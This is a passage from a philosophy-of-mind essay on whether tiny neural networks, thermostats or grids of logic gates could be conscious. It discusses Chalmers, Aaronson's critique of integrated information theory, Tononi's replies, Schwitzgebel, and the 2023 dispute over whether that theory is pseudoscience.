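Adding thought would also change the theory's implications for Smallville. The original agents already have a language model and stored beliefs and desires, so if the redesigned agents can think, the original ones presumably can too. According to the completed theory, a programmer could then make a thinking system conscious by adding modules and a selection rule, although a similar arrangement in a few neurons would produce no experience. This raises the question of whether consciousness depends mostly on thought rather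 than on the modules and selection rule.

Workspace theorists have a possible answer. Dehaene and Naccache report that when the Anthropic researchers disabled the strongest representations in Claude's J-space, Claude kept most of its basic abilities but did worse on tasks that needed flexible reasoning. If thinking generally depends on a workspace in this way, a theorist who requires thought is describing more fully what a workspace has to do, rather than adding a separate ingredient. Five neurons that broadcast a signal to one another don't meet that fuller description.

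## Whether a small network could be conscious

A theorist can accept that the small network is conscious instead of adding a condition to her theory. Integrated information theorists do this, and nobody can refute them by examining the network. The argument therefore needs other support for its third premise, that the network has no experience.

Herzog and colleagues gave little argument that small networks are not conscious. They wrote that a theory needs further components "if one does not want to attribute consciousness to such small networks", and left that choice to the reader. They came closest to defending the claim when they worried about how a single consciousness could be made up of many tiny ones. But that worry gives no reason to think that an isolated pair of neurons feels nothing.

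Theorists who set demanding conditions for consciousness can also respond directly to the worry that one brain would contain many conscious networks. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* allows that small networks could have a simple and limited consciousness, and it treats each complete copy of the required organisation as separately conscious. According to the paper, a normally connected brain contains only one copy, and split-brain patients are the only clear evidence of more.

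### Where the premise gets its support

Most people find it obvious that two neurons feel nothing. Albantakis suggests that such intuitions come from linking consciousness to intelligence, probably because the two seem closely connected in animals. A loop of two neurons has no intelligence, so it seems to have no experience either. If the link holds only among animals, this impression is weak evidence about loops. Still, explaining where an intuition comes from doesn't show that it is wrong, since people can learn a correct rule from familiar cases.

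A better reason to doubt that the network is conscious is that it does nothing that experience would help to explain. Pain helps explain why a woman cries out and grips her hand, but the weights and thresholds of two units fully explain why a pulse passes back and forth between them. This is a good reason not to believe that the loop is conscious, but a weaker reason to believe that it isn't. Giulio Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch point out in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015) that behaviour can mislead us in both directions. A sleepwalker may walk and speak while experiencing nothing, and a motionless sleeper may be having a vivid dream. We know about dreams because people describe them after waking, but the loop couldn't report an experience even if it had one.

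Neuroscientists might also one day explain the woman's cry entirely in terms of her neurons. A functionalist would still say that she felt pain, because functionalists think the neural explanation describes the pain at a finer level. Someone who thinks the loop is conscious can say the same about an explanation in terms of its weights and thresholds.

The premise could instead come from a theory. If Michel and Lau are right that experience requires a connection to general beliefs and reasoning, then two neurons have no experience. But anyone who accepts their theory already rejects the claim that feedback is sufficient for consciousness, and doesn't need a small network to refute it. Someone who believes that feedback is sufficient will reject Michel and Lau's theory.

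### Chalmers and the thermostat

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers asked what it is like to be a thermostat, and took seriously the possibility that it is like something. He makes a similar argument in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*. Lloyd had modeled consciousness with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Chalmers asked why Lloyd should not go on to a simpler system such as a thermostat, which also takes an input, transforms it quickly and produces an output. He argued that if five units can be a model of consciousness, one unit should teach us something too.

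Chalmers then looked for a requirement that would exclude the thermostat. Requiring the ability to report experiences would exclude dogs and cats, which presumably have them. Requiring the ability to think about one's experiences is also too strict, since a dog might see without being able to reflect on seeing. Requiring complexity doesn't help without an explanation of what the complexity is for. Life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction do, but he could find no comparable function that experience needs.

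Without such a requirement, he saw little reason to stop at dogs and cats. Mice and flies lack language, and perhaps any concept of themselves, but it isn't clear why experience should need these. The most essential feature of human colour vision seemed to him to be that the brain distinguishes between colours and makes the result available for controlling behaviour. A very simple system might do that. He asked readers to imagine a damaged creature that has lost the ability to distinguish anything except hot from cold. It would still have experiences, and a thermostat makes the same distinction. He concluded that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

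This argument shows that it is hard to draw a line between conscious and unconscious systems, but there may still be one. A similar series runs from dogs to bacteria to viruses to growing crystals, and we need not conclude from it that crystals are slightly alive. Biologists can exclude crystals because they know what living things do and can see which of those things a crystal doesn't do. As Chalmers points out, there is no agreed list of what experience requires, but that isn't evidence that a thermostat meets all the requirements.

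His description of colour vision fits a thermostat only if we interpret it loosely, because the "overall system" that receives the information in a thermostat is just a switch.

The case for conscious thermostats is stronger if one accepts two of Chalmers's other views. He thinks that a system's organisation determines its experience, whatever the system is made of, so he can't exclude a thermostat for being metal. He also thinks that physical facts don't logically guarantee experience, so nature must have basic laws connecting the two. In the book, he speculates that these laws concern information, and that a physical state carrying information also has an experiential side. A thermostat that can heat, cool or do nothing would then have three very simple experiences. Basic laws tend to be simple, and a law that applied only above some level of complexity would look odd. A functionalist who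 identifies experience with a complicated function has no such reason to expect simple devices to have experiences.

Chalmers also argued in his commentary that even if NETtalk were conscious, its workings wouldn't explain why. A larger model would explain more abilities but leave the same gap, which suggests that the simplicity of a small model makes it easier to see a problem that all such models share. If he is right, Herzog and colleagues were wrong to expect that the correct connectivity or degree of complexity would complete the explanation. Their argument would still show that particular conditions are insufficient for consciousness if the small networks lack experience, which Chalmers doesn't assume.

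### A grid with more consciousness than a person

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the best-known argument for holding theories to common sense. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson (2014) showed that a simple system can have an enormous phi, using an earlier definition of phi than the one described above. To calculate it, one divides the units into two groups, gives the first group random values while holding the second fixed, and measures in bits how much the second group's next state varies. One then swaps the groups, repeats the measurement, and adds the two results. Phi is the total for the division with the smallest ratio of total to size of the smaller group.

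In an invented example with two units, P and Q, each holds a number from 0 to 4, and the arithmetic starts again from 0 after 4. At each step,

new P = P + Q

new Q = P + 2Q

If Q is fixed and P is random, the new Q is equally likely to be any of the five numbers, so its entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The same is true of the new P if P is fixed and Q is random. The network can be divided in only one way, so phi is the sum of these two values, about 4.6 bits.

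Aaronson did this with n units and a much larger table of multipliers, chosen so that every group of outputs depends as much as possible on every group of inputs. At first all the divisions tied, which left phi undefined. He had to reduce the mixing to get a definite value, and he took this as a sign that the definition was fragile. If each unit can hold p different values, the result is

Φ = (n/2) × log₂ p

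or half of all the information the system can hold. With about 10¹⁴ units, phi would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain. Yet the system only performs a calculation like those that DVD players use to correct errors. Aaronson added that one could feed its output back in as input, so the lack of a loop isn't an escape.

Tononi replied in an essay that Aaronson quotes in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that such a system would be conscious, and added that even a flat grid of XOR gates would be if it were large enough. A two-input XOR gate turns on when exactly one input is on. Aaronson estimates that phi for a square grid of n gates grows roughly as √n, without limit, so a grid with a hundred times as many gates has about ten times the phi. In a single line of gates, phi stays small however long the line is.

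Herzog and colleagues thought that a line of ten billion neurons was no better a candidate for consciousness than a line of three. Integrated information theory has a similar implication for the line but not for a grid, although both consist of simple parts repeated many times.

Tononi tried to make the conscious grid seem less absurd by asking readers to imagine staring at a blank wall. The experience seems empty, but it includes many positions, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. He argued that something physical must have the same structure, and that a grid does. Aaronson replied that looking at a rope also involves experiencing ordered positions, yet Tononi's theory denies that a line of gates is conscious in the way a grid is. He also objected that the experience of a wall belongs to the person looking at it, not to the wall.

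### What the grid implies for two neurons

Aaronson's objection to integrated information theory doesn't apply directly to tiny networks. He objected that the theory made his systems more conscious than people, and wrote that it "would be fine" if it made them only slightly conscious. He assumed that people are more conscious than DVD players, and a two-unit loop with a phi of 1 doesn't violate that assumption. Someone could therefore reject the theory because of his grid and still believe that two neurons have a trace of experience.

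Aaronson's method does apply to small networks. He argued that we have no agreed definition of consciousness to test theories against, so we must start from clear cases. People are conscious when awake, but rocks, walls and toasters are not. He compared this to judging a thermometer. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, we would conclude that it was broken, because part of what we mean by "hot" is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. By this standard, a pair of neurons seems to belong among the clear cases of things that are not conscious.

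Adam McKenty, a reader of Aaronson's blog, objected to the comparison. We can feel heat in many objects, but each of us directly observes only our own consciousness. McKenty imagined people who could feel heat only in an electric kettle. They would notice that it gets hot when someone plugs it in and switches it on, and might conclude that a frying pan can't be hot because it has no plug. Their rule would work for kettles and similar appliances, but not for everything that can be hot.

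Aaronson agreed, and answered that the proper counterpart of heat is the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. This makes his clear cases easier to defend, because a pair of neurons plainly lacks intelligence, but less useful for the small network argument, whose third premise is about experience, not its signs.

Aaronson also argued that Tononi relies on common sense inconsistently. The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but people who lose most of it have trouble walking and speaking clearly but do not report any loss of consciousness. Tononi counts this in favour of his theory, because the cerebellum consists of modules that hardly interact and should have a low phi. Aaronson asked how Tononi knows that the cerebellum has no separate consciousness. If common sense is enough to rule that out, he argued, it should also be enough to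 rule out a conscious grid.

Tononi can answer part of this objection. Patients' reports are evidence that the cerebellum contributes little to *their* consciousness, as his theory predicts, and no one has a comparable report about a grid. But if he claims only this, the evidence supports a theory of which parts of a brain contribute to the speaker's consciousness. It gives much less support to a theory of every physical system, including an isolated pair of units.

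Tononi and Koch think scientists can test the theory where consciousness is easy to assess, then extrapolate to cases where it isn't. Researchers have sent magnetic pulses into people's brains and measured how complex the electrical response was. The complexity was lower in deep sleep, under several anaesthetics and in some brain-damaged patients, and high in every conscious person tested at the time. Tononi and Koch liken using such results to draw conclusions about photodiodes to using general relativity to predict black holes, whose existence astronomers later confirmed. They also point out that matter one degree above absolute zero still contains some heat. Similarly, a system could have some experience, but far too little for anyone to notice.

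The comparison with black holes makes the theory look better supported than it is, because nobody has described an observation that could confirm experience in a photodiode. The human evidence also fits a rival theory in which consciousness equals phi above some threshold and is zero below it, as long as the threshold is lower than the phi of any conscious person. The two theories make the same predictions about everyone in the experiments. Choosing between them means weighing the simplicity of the original against the intuition, which the rival preserves, that photodiodes are not conscious. *The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) goes further and argues that a deliberately trivial theory could explain the existing evidence just as well.

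### Whether strangeness counts against a theory

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that every well-developed theory of the mind implies something that most people find bizarre. Dualists, who believe in immaterial minds, have to say which animals have such minds and how an immaterial mind moves a body. Materialists have to say why brains are conscious but other organised systems aren't. Schwitzgebel thinks common sense is inconsistent about minds, so no consistent theory could agree with all of it. He calls his position "crazyism", the view that some bizarre claim about the mind must be true even though we have no decisive reason to believe it.

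Schwitzgebel's best-known example is the United States. Its people exchange enormous amounts of information, and together they respond to threats, monitor the country's condition and plan for its future. A materialist who thinks that such abilities make a brain conscious needs a reason to deny that the country is conscious too. Aaronson recommended a post in which Schwitzgebel used this example against Tononi.

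Tononi and Koch reply that, under the theory, only the system with the highest phi among overlapping systems is conscious. In their example, five small groups of units, each with a phi of 0.19, form a larger system with a phi of only 0.03, so only the small groups are conscious. Likewise, two people in conversation each have a mind, but the pair does not. The same rule implies that if a future device connected their brains closely enough, one new mind would replace both of theirs. So the theory avoids implying that a country is conscious, but it has another strange implication, as Schwitzgebel would expect.

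His work gives us a good reason not to reject a theory just because one of its implications is hard to believe, but it gives less support to the idea that small networks might be conscious. Many of his examples, such as aliens with ant colonies in place of brains, behave intelligently but have an unfamiliar structure. They suggest that we pay too much attention to what a system looks like inside. A two-neuron loop doesn't behave intelligently, so correcting that bias wouldn't make it a better candidate. And even if every theory has some strange implication, theorists don't all have to accept this one. Someone who thinks consciousness requires flexible reasoning can deny that the loop is conscious, though she may then have to deny that babies are conscious or accept that countries are.

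### The dispute over pseudoscience

Implausible attributions of consciousness also played a part in a public dispute about whether integrated information theory is scientific. In 2023, more than 100 academics signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. In an extract reproduced in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, they complained that even plants may be conscious on some interpretations of the theory. They wrote that "given its panpsychist commitments", the theory should be labelled pseudoscience until it is testable as a whole.

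*Nature Neuroscience* published both sides. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sets out the critics' case, and its many co-authors include Doerig and Cleeremans. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (2025) that their theory accounts for consciousness in objective, testable terms, and that the attack exposed a crisis in the functionalist approach.

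The letter combined two complaints, implausibility and untestability, but a claim can be implausible and still testable, as the claim that the earth moves once was. And if the claim that a plant or a pair of neurons has experience is untestable, so is the claim that it doesn't. Critics can still reasonably say that the burden of proof lies with whoever attributes experience to something that shows no sign of it, but that rule doesn't test whether the experience is there.

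In *The consciousness-first commitment of integrated information theory*, Hendren (2026) defends the theory by arguing that experience is the one thing that exists immediately and irrefutably, while everything we say about the world beyond it is an inference. That may be a good reason to start a theory from experience, but it doesn't make the inference that a photodiode is conscious any safer, because we start from our own experience and would still have to infer any experience the photodiode has.

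### How confident one has to be

The philosopher Adam Pautz observes in *What is IIT?* (2018) that critics see implications like these as reducing the theory to absurdity, while its proponents see them as discoveries. He doesn't think such objections are decisive. Probability gives a way to describe the disagreement without settling it. If a theory T implies that a network is conscious, then T can't be more probable than the network's being conscious:

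P(T) ≤ P(the network is conscious)

Someone who is 99% sure that a pair of neurons feels nothing can consistently give at most a 1% probability to any theory that implies the pair is conscious. Someone who is 20% confident in integrated information theory has to be at least 20% confident that a pair with the right wiring is conscious. If she holds both views, which probability she should change depends on whether her reasons for the theory are better than her reasons for the intuition.

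The evidence for functionalist theories that count a pair of neurons as conscious currently comes almost entirely from humans, and theories that exclude the pair can often explain the same results. Someone who is already fairly sure that two neurons feel nothing therefore has little reason to change her mind, though no experiment justifies certainty.
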